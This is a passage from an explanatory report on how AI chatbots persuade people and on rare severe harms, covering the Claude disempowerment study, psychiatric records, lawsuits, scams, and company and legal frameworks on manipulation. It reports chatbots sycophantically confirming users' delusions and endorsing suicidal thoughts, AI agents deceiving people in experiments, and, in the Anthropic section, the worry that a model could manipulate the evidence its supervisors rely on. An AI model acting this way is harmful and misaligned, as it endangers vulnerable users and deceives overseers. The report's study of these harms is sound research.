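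Even if every flag were correct, 560,000 users would not be a surprising number. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia. If ChatGPT's users resembled the world's population, about 2.7 million of them would have it, and others would have bipolar disorder, which causes mania. So we would expect hundreds of thousands of users to show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone's mental health.

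The count would also look the same if ChatGPT had large effects. If it had made 28,000 of the 560,000 people (5%) worse and persuaded another 56,000 (10%) to get help, OpenAI would still have reported 0.07%.

How the chatbot replies to these people matters more. OpenAI estimates that an update to its GPT-5 model reduced the share of replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%, depending on the problem, but it did not publish the share itself. A 65% reduction would leave 3.5% of replies falling short if the earlier share was 10%, but only 0.35% if it was 1%. In a test of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, 91% of the updated model's replies met the standard, up from 77%. Clinicians who judged replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so whether a reply meets the standard is partly a matter of opinion.

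### Conversations that distort a user's judgment

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and two other institutions, looked at what the chatbot did as well as how its users seemed. They studied "disempowerment", which they define as being left with false beliefs, value judgments that are not really one's own, or actions that conflict with one's values. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small AI model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe".

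The larger model classified 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, meaning that Claude confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 like this daily.

The researchers call this a potential because they could not see what users did after the conversation, so they also looked for signs that the harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 of the 1.5 million, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. Some had ended relationships, moved home or confronted people they thought were conspiring against them. In another 0.018%, users had acted against their own values. They had typically sent a message that Claude had drafted and regretted it, with some writing "It wasn't me" afterwards.

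These are shares of conversations, so someone who had 20 such conversations could be counted 20 times. OpenAI's 0.07% is a share of people, and the similarity between the two numbers is a coincidence.

Sharma and colleagues consider their figures for actual harm a lower bound, because many users never return to tell the chatbot what happened. False alarms, however, would make the figures too high. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one step of human ratings on a four-step scale, but a one-step difference could mean that the model rated a conversation "severe" when a person would call it "moderate". The true share of severe cases could therefore be quite different.

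The risk varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software. Software made up about 40% of all conversations, and if more programmers started using Claude, the overall rate would fall even if the risk within each subject stayed the same.

### What psychiatric records show

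Hospital records have the advantage that clinicians have examined the patients. In the Central Denmark Region, researchers searched the notes of all 53,974 patients who had contact with psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025 for the words "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", including common misspellings. They found these words in the notes of 126 patients. Two assessors judged that the notes of 38 patients were consistent with a harmful effect. The most common problems were delusions (11 patients), suicidality or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for example to learn about their condition or feel less lonely.

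The 38 patients are 0.07% of everyone treated, but 30% of those whose notes mention a chatbot. Neither figure is a rate of harm. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so the 0.07% is probably too low. They were probably more likely to write about chatbot use when it seemed to cause trouble, which would make the 30% too high.

Individual case reports give more detail but rarely point to one cause. Shah and Morrin's patient had a substance-induced psychosis, and they saw the chatbot as one of several factors that affected his behaviour and engagement with treatment, not as the primary cause of the psychosis. Clinicians may also lack the most useful evidence because, according to *The Parallel Consultation*, some patients tell their doctors that they use a chatbot but not what they discuss with it.

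### Dependence and loneliness

The best experimental evidence on dependence comes from the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues mentioned earlier, a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice. They also assigned each person to have personal conversations, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. Everyone was supposed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

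Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one makes people lonelier than not using one. It found no significant difference between the conditions, which shows only that the assigned voice and subject mattered little for typical participants, who used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day.

The trial was also too small to include many people with a severe problem. If 0.15% of people show signs of heightened attachment, as OpenAI estimates, we would expect one or two among 981 participants. The most dependent users in the study of Claude had conversations of 40 to over 300 exchanges. Some asked whether to shower or eat first, and worried about reaching their message limit.

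### Lawsuits

Court cases contain the most detailed accounts of severe harm, but a complaint gives only one side's version. In early 2026, a San Francisco court brought together a group of cases against OpenAI, numbering 12 according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) and 13 according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that there were about two dozen lawsuits by July, and that plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more.

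One of the newer cases concerns the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED that ChatGPT had led Mathias to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer. By the father's account, the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. The logs could confirm that Mathias and ChatGPT discussed these ideas at length, but a court would still have to decide whether the conversations contributed to his death.

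The eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 mainly accuse it of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. Bernard and Hendrix note that the states share the same lawyers and that large passages of their complaints are identical. The complaints are therefore not eight independent pieces of evidence that ChatGPT is dangerous.

Like other reports, lawsuits cannot show how common a harm is, but they can uncover evidence that outside researchers hardly ever see, such as chat logs. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* describes a case in which the court ordered OpenAI to give a man's chat logs to the lawyers of a woman who said he was a danger to her.

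### Do chatbots cause the harm or attract people in distress?

The main evidence that chatbots cause severe harms is what they have written. In the most worrying conversations that Sharma and colleagues describe, Claude treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof that someone was persecuting the user, using words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Users asked whether they were crazy, took each answer as further proof and came back with a more elaborate story. Most conversations that could distort someone's view of reality escalated in this way. *The Parallel Consultation* describes a proposed "amplification spiral", in which a chatbot adopts the user's language, tailors its answers to them and agrees too readily, so that the two build up the delusion together.

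Sharma and colleagues found signs of disempowerment more often when users seemed more vulnerable. This resembles a dose–response relationship, in which more of a cause produces more of an effect. But the same AI model rated both vulnerability and disempowerment from the same transcript. Someone who describes a delusion in detail would probably score high on vulnerability and on distorted beliefs, whatever Claude wrote.

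In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the chatbot's contribution by simulating conversations. They found 1,166 people who had posted at least 100 times in Reddit communities about experiences such as paranoia and hallucinations. A language model imitated each person, using five of their old posts, and talked with another language model for 34 turns. The imitated users' language became steadily more similar to posts from those communities, while the language of imitated ordinary Reddit users stayed about as similar as before or became less similar.

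The increase was much smaller when the researchers adjusted the chatbot's replies to how delusional the user's language had become. The simulated users were the same and only the replies differed, which suggests that a chatbot's replies can affect the direction of such a conversation. But no real people took part, and a language model imitating someone in distress may escalate when the real person would not.

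The case for selection is that unwell people seek out chatbots. In the surveys covered by *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, between 24% and 48.7% of users turned to them for mental health. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* reports that similar estimates for psychiatric patients are largely missing, so we don't know how much more they use chatbots than other people do. Some plaintiffs were already ill. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT worsened his existing delusions.

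*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. Compulsive chatbot use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people may come first, but these could be early symptoms. People had delusions involving radio and television long before chatbots existed, so a delusion about AI does not show that AI caused it.

Both explanations can be true at once. Suppose 1% of the population is prone to delusions, and 5% of prone people have an episode each year. Suppose also that a chatbot has a million users, that 2% of them (20,000 people) are prone to delusions, and that using it raises their yearly risk from 5% to 6%.

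| | Episodes among a million people |
|---|---|
| Expected in the general population | 500 |
| Expected among these users without the chatbot | 1,000 |
| Observed among these users | 1,200 |

Someone who compared the users with the general population would attribute 700 episodes to the chatbot, although it caused only 200. Selection accounts for the other 500. Selection also doubled the real harm, because the chatbot would have caused only 100 episodes if it had attracted the usual 10,000 prone people.

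The existing evidence is not enough to fill in such a table with real numbers. It is plausible from this evidence that chatbots worsen delusions in some people, especially those who are already ill. The evidence that chatbots make healthy people psychotic is much weaker.

### Scams

Fraud can do great damage even if it hardly ever works. If scammers contact 100,000 people and ten of them lose £50,000 each, the average loss per person contacted is only £5.

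In a romance-baiting scam, someone builds an online relationship with a victim over weeks and then pushes a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel et al., 2025) tested whether AI could do the relationship-building. Participants exchanged messages for a week with a human and with an AI agent, without being told that one was an AI. They trusted the AI more, and 46% complied with its harmless request at the end, compared with 18% for the human's.

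The trial had only about 20 participants, so the true gap could be much smaller. Agreeing to something harmless is also much easier than handing over one's savings. But the trial lasted far longer than the roughly ten-minute conversations in most persuasion experiments, and the researchers' interviews with people inside the scam industry suggest that AI is already widely used there. AI could do harm in this business without being more persuasive than people, because one criminal could use it to run thousands of conversations at once.

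Ethical limits on research may make AI look less capable of fraud than it is. Linch describes a covert experiment in which researchers from Zurich had AI accounts argue with people on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView. The accounts invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, and changed more minds than about 98% of the forum's human users. Linch considers the study unethical but realistic, because criminals will lie too.

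### Violence

The best-documented case of a chatbot encouraging violence happened before ChatGPT was released. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, who was 19, broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. In the preceding weeks he had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika. When he told it that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. In 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years, starting in a psychiatric hospital.

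A court has examined this case, but that does not mean the chatbot caused the attack. Chail wanted revenge for a massacre that British troops carried out in India in 1919, and had earlier tried to join the armed forces to get close to the royal family. The judge found that he had homicidal thoughts before he became psychotic. So the chatbot did not give him the idea, though it may have strengthened his resolve. If he had confided in a person instead, that person might have called the police.

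Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker, killed his mother and then himself in 2025. Lawsuits over the deaths allege that ChatGPT validated his belief that his mother was spying on him and convinced him that he was a "warrior with divine purpose", according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In April 2026 a federal judge refused, on procedural grounds, to put one of the suits on hold. The federal case concerns Soelberg's suicide and the state case his mother's death, so the state court might not resolve everything, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

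Nobody can estimate a rate from so few cases. Patel and Hussain (2024), in *Do AI Chatbots Incite Harmful Behaviours in Mental Health Patients?*, found very little discussion of how chatbots might lead people with mental illness to commit crimes. Chatbots, like video games, are so widely used that some violent people will have used them. But chat logs are more informative than a killer's game collection, because investigators can see whether the chatbot encouraged the particular act.

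### Persuading powerful people

Some writers worry about a harm that nobody has observed, in which an AI system persuades one person with unusual power. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay about AI systems with goals their developers did not intend, argues that without safeguards such a system could get most people to do something "slightly crazy". For example, it might convince someone that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them. The essay argues that AI probably won't make people believe absurdities such as 1 + 1 = 3, and wouldn't need to.

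The AI might not need to argue especially well either. In the discussion of *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, one participant suggests that most of the AI's influence would come from trust and control of information. An official whose assistant has been right a thousand times may stop checking its work. If the assistant also decides which reports the official sees, it could mislead them by leaving something out.

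*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* recounts a disagreement about whether persuasion could give an AI real power. The author's friend argued that people already compete fiercely for power and adapt to new tricks, so nobody can hack a society overnight as they might hack a computer. The author replied that some historical figures have taken over countries, and that an AI could help a suitable person do the same. History shows that this is possible, but it is a poor guide to how likely it is, because we remember the few who succeeded better than the many who tried similar methods and failed.

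There is almost no direct evidence on whether AI conversations have misled senior officials. The persuasion experiments tested members of the public who, unlike senior officials, had no staff to consult and no rivals watching for mistakes. Britain's AI Security Institute sees little evidence that anyone is using conversational AI to persuade people maliciously at scale. That is somewhat reassuring about mass campaigns, but it is very weak evidence about whether an AI has misled a single minister or general, who might never realise or admit it. The possibility is a reason to study how officials use AI, but we can't estimate its probability from the existing data.

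### Is sycophancy persuasion?

A chatbot can confirm a user's delusions without anyone instructing it to, whereas scammers set out to persuade people. Sharma and colleagues found that sycophantic agreement was the most common mechanism in conversations that could distort someone's view of reality, while outright fabrication was rare. Users usually already held the belief and asked the chatbot to endorse it.

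Whether this counts as persuasion depends on the definition. El-Sayed and colleagues count reinforcing a belief as persuasion, while Simon's narrower definition mostly excludes this kind of agreement. Some of the harms alleged in the lawsuits are not persuasion by either definition. For example, a chatbot that tells a suicidal person how to harm themselves gives them dangerous information but may not change what they want.

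The distinction matters because most experiments test directed persuasion, in which researchers give the chatbot a side to argue. A sycophantic chatbot pushes different people in different directions. Suppose 1,000 people talk to one about their relationships. Half suspect that their partner is unfaithful, and the chatbot makes them 10 points more suspicious. The other half trust their partner, and it makes them 10 points less suspicious. The average change in suspicion is

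(500 × 10 − 500 × 10) ÷ 1,000 = 0.

An experimenter who looked only at the average would conclude that the chatbot had no effect. To detect the sycophancy, they would have to record each person's starting view and measure how far that person moved in the same direction, which is 10 points for everyone.

A sycophantic chatbot could do badly on a test of directed persuasion, because to change someone's mind it has to disagree with them, as the chatbots that weakened belief in conspiracy theories did. A chatbot that gives way at the first objection would seem unpersuasive, but it could be more dangerous to a person who is becoming delusional.

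Sycophancy can also increase without anyone intending to influence users. Companies train chatbots partly on what people prefer, and users rated the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged as moderate or severe more favorably than average. Among rated conversations, the flagged ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know whether this was because the models had changed or because different people had started giving ratings.

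## What do company safety rules and laws count as a persuasion risk?

None of the main rules on AI persuasion limits how much a chatbot may influence the average user. Companies' safety frameworks mostly cover very large-scale harm, while European law and some American state laws also protect individuals. A small average effect therefore matters under only some of these rules.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

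OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a new model needs more safeguards before release. In the first version, from 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. It graded each risk from "low" to "critical". A model would have reached the critical level for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. This threshold measures a model's effect on typical people, so a chatbot that severely harmed one user in 10,000 and had no effect on the rest would have fallen far short of it.

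OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from its list of risks. It now focuses on severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a risk must now be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible to make the list. A slow change in public opinion does not fit the last criterion well, because a company could notice it and change its chatbot.

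OpenAI now deals with persuasion through its Model Spec (a document describing how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe suggested to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators rather than a core risk.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a "research category", the group for risks that could be severe but do not yet meet all the criteria. He thought including persuasion was one of the best features of the original framework, and one that other companies' frameworks lacked.

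The Model Spec can address sycophancy and other everyday behaviour that a framework for catastrophes would ignore, so persuasion may get some attention it would not have had before. But under its 2025 framework, OpenAI no longer sets a level of persuasiveness that would require extra safeguards, so no test of persuasion could lead to a finding like the one it has made about cyber capabilities. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra.

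### Google DeepMind's threshold

Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to its framework. In the April 2026 version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must also be reasonably likely to cause additional harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

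Strong persuasion is therefore not enough by itself to meet Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation. A model that helped a criminal take the savings of 50 people would have changed behaviour in a high-stakes context, but probably would not have caused harm at severe scale. For biological and similar weapons, the company also has a lower threshold for harm that is significant but not severe. It has no such threshold for manipulation, though it may add lower thresholds for other risks later.

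Google also classes manipulation as a misuse risk, meaning that someone deliberately uses the model to do damage. If a chatbot worsens a user's delusions by agreeing with them, nobody has misused it, so this threshold does not apply, though Google's other safety policies may.

Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory because research on severe manipulation is at an early stage. It recommends only moderately strict protection against theft of a model that reaches it, arguing that harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself. That argument is reasonable for propaganda, which journalists and rival campaigns can expose, but less convincing for a private crisis, where nobody else may see the conversation.

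### What Google DeepMind's experiments found

Google DeepMind's main published test of manipulation is *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, from March 2026. It covers nine experiments with 10,101 people: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India. Each person answered a question about public policy, finance or health on a scale from 0 to 100.

The researchers then randomly divided participants into three groups. The first read cards with one-sided information. The second talked with the model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive anyone. The third talked with the same model, but with instructions to use manipulative tactics. Participants in the second and third groups had at least five exchanges with the model before answering again.

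In the policy experiments, participants could then sign a petition and donate part of a bonus. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one, and could stake extra money on their choice. In the health experiments, they compared two food supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial of one. The researchers had invented the funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

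The table shows how many people who began on the other side switched to the side the cards or the model favoured. These figures are calculated from the published counts.

| Subject | One-sided cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The cards already argued for one side, so the differences show what a conversation added to biased reading material. In finance, 327 people changed sides and 175 did not when the model had instructions to manipulate, compared with 153 and 282 among people who read the cards. The odds ratio is

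(327 ÷ 175) ÷ (153 ÷ 282) ≈ 3.4.

In health, the model did better than the cards only when it was told to manipulate. The researchers suggest that Gemini's built-in safeguards on medical subjects may have made it less engaging. The health cards, which looked like customer reviews, were also unusually persuasive.

These figures count the people who crossed the midpoint, which an average can hide, but they do not show how far anyone moved. Someone who went from 49 to 51 counts as having changed sides, just like someone who went from 5 to 95.

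The effects on behaviour were smaller. In finance, about 60% of people who talked with the model staked some of their extra money, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. The conversations had no detectable effect on policy donations or on willingness to pay for a supplement.

Another language model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the tested model had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. In separate conversations with simulated users, a model told simply to help them decide used such tactics in 1.9% of replies. These rates are approximate because the model that searched for the tactics was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set of difficult ones.

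More manipulation did not reliably mean more persuasion. Instructing the model to manipulate people more than tripled its rate of manipulative replies about policy, but did not significantly increase the share of people who changed sides. People tended to move less towards the model's side when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it blamed an outside group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are correlations, and the model may have turned to fear or guilt when someone was already resisting.

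Manipulative replies can fail to persuade, so a company can't judge how persuasive a model is by counting them. But it shouldn't ignore the ones that fail, because manipulation can wrong someone without changing their mind.

Results from one country may not apply to another. In comparisons of India with Britain or the United States, 22 of 24 tests showed a significant difference. On policy and health questions, Indian participants were more likely to act, although their beliefs had strengthened less.

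The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested vulnerable people or companionship. They measured only mild outcomes, partly for ethical reasons and partly because small harms to individuals could add up to a large harm to society. The experiments are therefore more useful for judging mass influence than rare crises.

Google DeepMind had already concluded in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the threshold for harmful manipulation. A model can therefore nearly double the share of people who change sides in a financial exercise and still fall below that threshold. This is consistent with a threshold based on severe damage, but someone told only that the model had "not reached the threshold" might wrongly conclude that it was unpersuasive.

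### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, which it describes as the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. The July 2026 version has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research, but none specifically for persuasion. Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and leaves other concerns to its usage rules and its research on AI's effects on society.

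Manipulation still appears in the policy as a way for an AI system to cause a catastrophe. One concern is that a model used inside an AI company could manipulate the evidence that staff rely on to judge its safety. Anthropic therefore says a developer might need to provide, among other things, evidence that its models do not tend to deceive or manipulate users. This concern is closer to the worry about persuading a few powerful people than to the worry about public opinion, because a model with almost no effect on the average voter could still mislead the engineers who supervise it.

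Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements and which lists harmful manipulation among the risks to assess. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on running an influence campaign, a version trained to be helpful without the usual safeguards scored in the range associated with the framework's "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. But the test used simulation, so it cannot show how real people would respond. The model also seems to have scored close to the maximum, and at that level the test cannot distinguish a capable model from a much more capable one.

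California's SB 53, one of the laws behind the compliance framework, took effect in January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve particular dangers, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a model that escapes its developer's control. If chatbot conversations contributed to 60 suicides in different places over a year, the deaths would probably not count because they would not be a single incident.

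### Europe's code for advanced models

The European Union has rules for both large-scale risks and harm to individuals. Its AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks", which can spread widely and affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) describes one way to meet these duties. Companies can choose whether to sign it, and following it does not conclusively prove that they have obeyed the law.

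The code lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that every signatory must assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. This risk covers models that could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. The code emphasises long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

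OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. OpenAI therefore has to assess manipulation in Europe even though it no longer tracks persuasion in its own framework. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. For models released before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

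The code's two targets require different evidence. In Velez and colleagues' field experiment, eight weeks of covert argument barely moved opinion. That result is relevant to the risk for large populations, but it provides almost no evidence about a minister who relies on an AI assistant every day.

### Europe's bans on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some practices outright. Unlike the code, it covers AI systems of any size. The first ban applies when all of these conditions hold:

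1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, or the company intends them to.
3. As a result, someone makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The second ban covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. It applies even without a manipulative technique, but the system must distort the person's behaviour and, as under the first ban, cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

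The harm condition excludes ordinary advertising and harmless attempts to influence people from the bans. Without it, regulators could spend their time on chatbots that exaggerate how quickly a sale will end. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* argues that a company testing a model before release needs a broader definition, because it can observe what the model writes but not yet how users will be affected.

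The third condition concerns an effect on an individual, which nobody can observe directly. A regulator could use experiments and chat logs as evidence, but would still have to infer what the person would otherwise have done. The words "reasonably likely" help because they allow the regulator to act on a dangerous practice without first proving that it has harmed someone.

The first ban may not cover sycophancy. It can apply even if a company did not intend the harm, but a chatbot that learned to flatter people because they rated flattery highly may not be using a "purposefully" manipulative technique. The second ban could apply if the user is a child or has a long-term mental illness. It is less clear whether it would protect an adult who is only briefly vulnerable, such as someone who has not slept for days after a bereavement.

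### Companion chatbots in New York and California

New York and California address one kind of severe harm more directly, through laws on AI companions. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's, SB 243, in January 2026. Both cover chatbots that can sustain a relationship with a user, and require companies to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot must refer them to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline.

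These duties require a company to respond to distressed users whether or not its chatbot caused the distress or changed anyone's mind. They therefore apply whether chatbots harm people or attract people who are already unwell, a question researchers have not settled. The argument for them is that a referral takes little effort and could save a life, whatever caused the distress.

Both laws also address prolonged use. New York requires AI companions to remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they are not talking to a human. California requires a similar reminder, with a suggestion to take a break, for users the company knows are children.

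New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day for violations of the state's law. In California, a person injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, California will also require annual reports on crisis referrals. Like other counts of users in distress, the referral numbers will not show how many people a chatbot harmed.

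The crisis procedures cover suicide and self-harm but not every severe harm. A user who believes the neighbours are spying on them, or who stops taking a prescribed medicine, may never mention suicide, so a company could follow the procedures fully while its chatbot kept confirming the delusion.

### What a small average effect would settle

Suppose a large, well-run experiment found that a new chatbot barely changed the average user's opinions. The table shows how much that finding would matter under each rule.

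| Rule | What it looks for | Relevance of a small average effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or comparable damage | None, because OpenAI does not track persuasion there |
| Google DeepMind's threshold | Substantial influence in high-stakes settings, with severe damage | Reassuring if the experiment covered those settings |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Catastrophes, including ones in which AI misleads its supervisors | Little, because a few people could be enough |
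| EU code of practice | Manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers | Reassuring about populations only |
| EU bans | Significant harm to a person or group | Little, because one group could suffer badly |
| New York and California laws | A procedure for users at risk of suicide | None, because the duty applies anyway |

Even where the finding is reassuring, it would not be conclusive. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on what a model can do when someone deliberately misuses it, so a test of the model's normal behaviour could miss the danger. A small effect can also decide a close election, and the EU code would treat that as a risk to democracy if someone had manipulated voters.

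The companies have good reasons to concentrate on large-scale damage. Their frameworks can delay a release or require expensive security, and applying such measures to every harmful conversation would make it hard to release any popular chatbot and would deprive users of the benefits. Laws that protect individuals start instead from the concern that a victim's injury is just as serious even if millions of other users are safe.

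These rules leave a gap when a chatbot gradually strengthens an adult's delusion without anyone intending it. The company frameworks set thresholds for much larger disasters, the European bans may not apply, and the state laws require a referral only if the person mentions suicide or self-harm. In the United States, the family's main remedy would be a lawsuit like those against OpenAI, usually brought only after the harm has occurred. The court would consider whether the product or the company's negligence contributed to that person's injury.

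## How can average effects and rare harms be weighed together?

A company or regulator with a limited budget may have to choose between preventing a slight harm to millions of people and preventing a grave harm to a few hundred. To compare the two, we can divide users into groups and calculate for each group

expected harm = number of users × chance of exposure × added chance of harm if exposed × severity.

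Adding up all the groups gives the total. The added chance counts only harm that would not have happened without the chatbot. The average change in opinion is not in the formula, so it matters only if it helps us estimate the added chance of harm.

### An estimate for 100 million users

If a chatbot with 100 million users raised the average user's yearly risk of a psychotic episode by 1 in 100,000, 1,000 more people would have an episode each year. The table shows one way to reach roughly that total. All the figures are invented. Exposure means discussing a paranoid fear with the chatbot, and severity is the number of years of healthy life lost per episode.

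| | Vulnerable users | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 1 million | 99 million |
| Chance of exposure | 20% | 2% |
| People exposed | 200,000 | 1,980,000 |
| Added chance of an episode if exposed | 1 in 250 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Additional episodes | 800 | 198 |
| Healthy years lost per episode | 2 | 1 |
| Healthy years lost in total | 1,600 | 198 |

Together, the two groups have 998 additional episodes and lose 1,798 healthy years.

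Doubling any one input for vulnerable users would add the same 1,600 years, so an input's importance depends mostly on how uncertain it is. The next table changes one input at a time for vulnerable users and keeps everything else fixed.

| Input | Range | Healthy years lost, both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Number of vulnerable users | 500,000 to 2 million | 1,000 to 3,400 |
| Chance of exposure | 10% to 40% | 1,000 to 3,400 |
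| Healthy years lost per episode | 1 to 4 | 1,000 to 3,400 |
| Added chance of an episode | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50 | 240 to 8,200 |

The answer depends mostly on the added chance of an episode. Companies can count their users and search conversations for paranoid fears, and clinicians know roughly how long episodes last. But nobody has measured the added chance, and ordinary experiments are too small to do so. It could even be negative. If talking to the chatbot prevented an episode in one of every 1,000 exposed vulnerable users, the chatbot would save about 200 healthy years overall.

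The formula works for harms that add up person by person, but it does not suit elections, where ten thousand changed votes may make no difference or may decide who governs. It makes more sense there to multiply the chance that persuasion changes the winner by the damage this would do.

### Many people at small risk

In the example, 1% of users have 80% of the additional episodes, which seems a good reason to concentrate on them. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued in 1985 that concentrating on a high-risk group can be a mistake, because many people at small risk may produce more cases than a few people at high risk. One of his examples was Down's syndrome. Mothers under 30 had the lowest risk, at 0.7 per 1,000 births, compared with at least 13 per 1,000 for mothers aged 40 and over. But the younger mothers had 78% of all babies and 51% of those with Down's syndrome, while mothers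 aged 40 and over had only 13% of the babies with the condition.

The same thing happens in our example if the added chance for other users is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. Each exposed person in that group then has a quarter of the added risk of an exposed vulnerable user, but the group has 1,980 additional episodes, compared with 800 among vulnerable users.

Rose distinguished two ways to prevent disease. A high-risk strategy finds and protects the people in most danger, while a population strategy slightly lowers everyone's risk. Rose calculated that lowering a whole population's blood pressure by 10 millimetres of mercury would prevent about 30% of the deaths attributable to blood pressure.

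Rose also warned that comparing individuals can hide a cause that affects everyone. If everybody smoked 20 cigarettes a day, people with lung cancer would smoke no more than people without it, and researchers would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Similarly, if nearly everyone used equally flattering chatbots, comparing users could show who was susceptible but not how much harm the flattery did.

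### What a small shift does at the extremes

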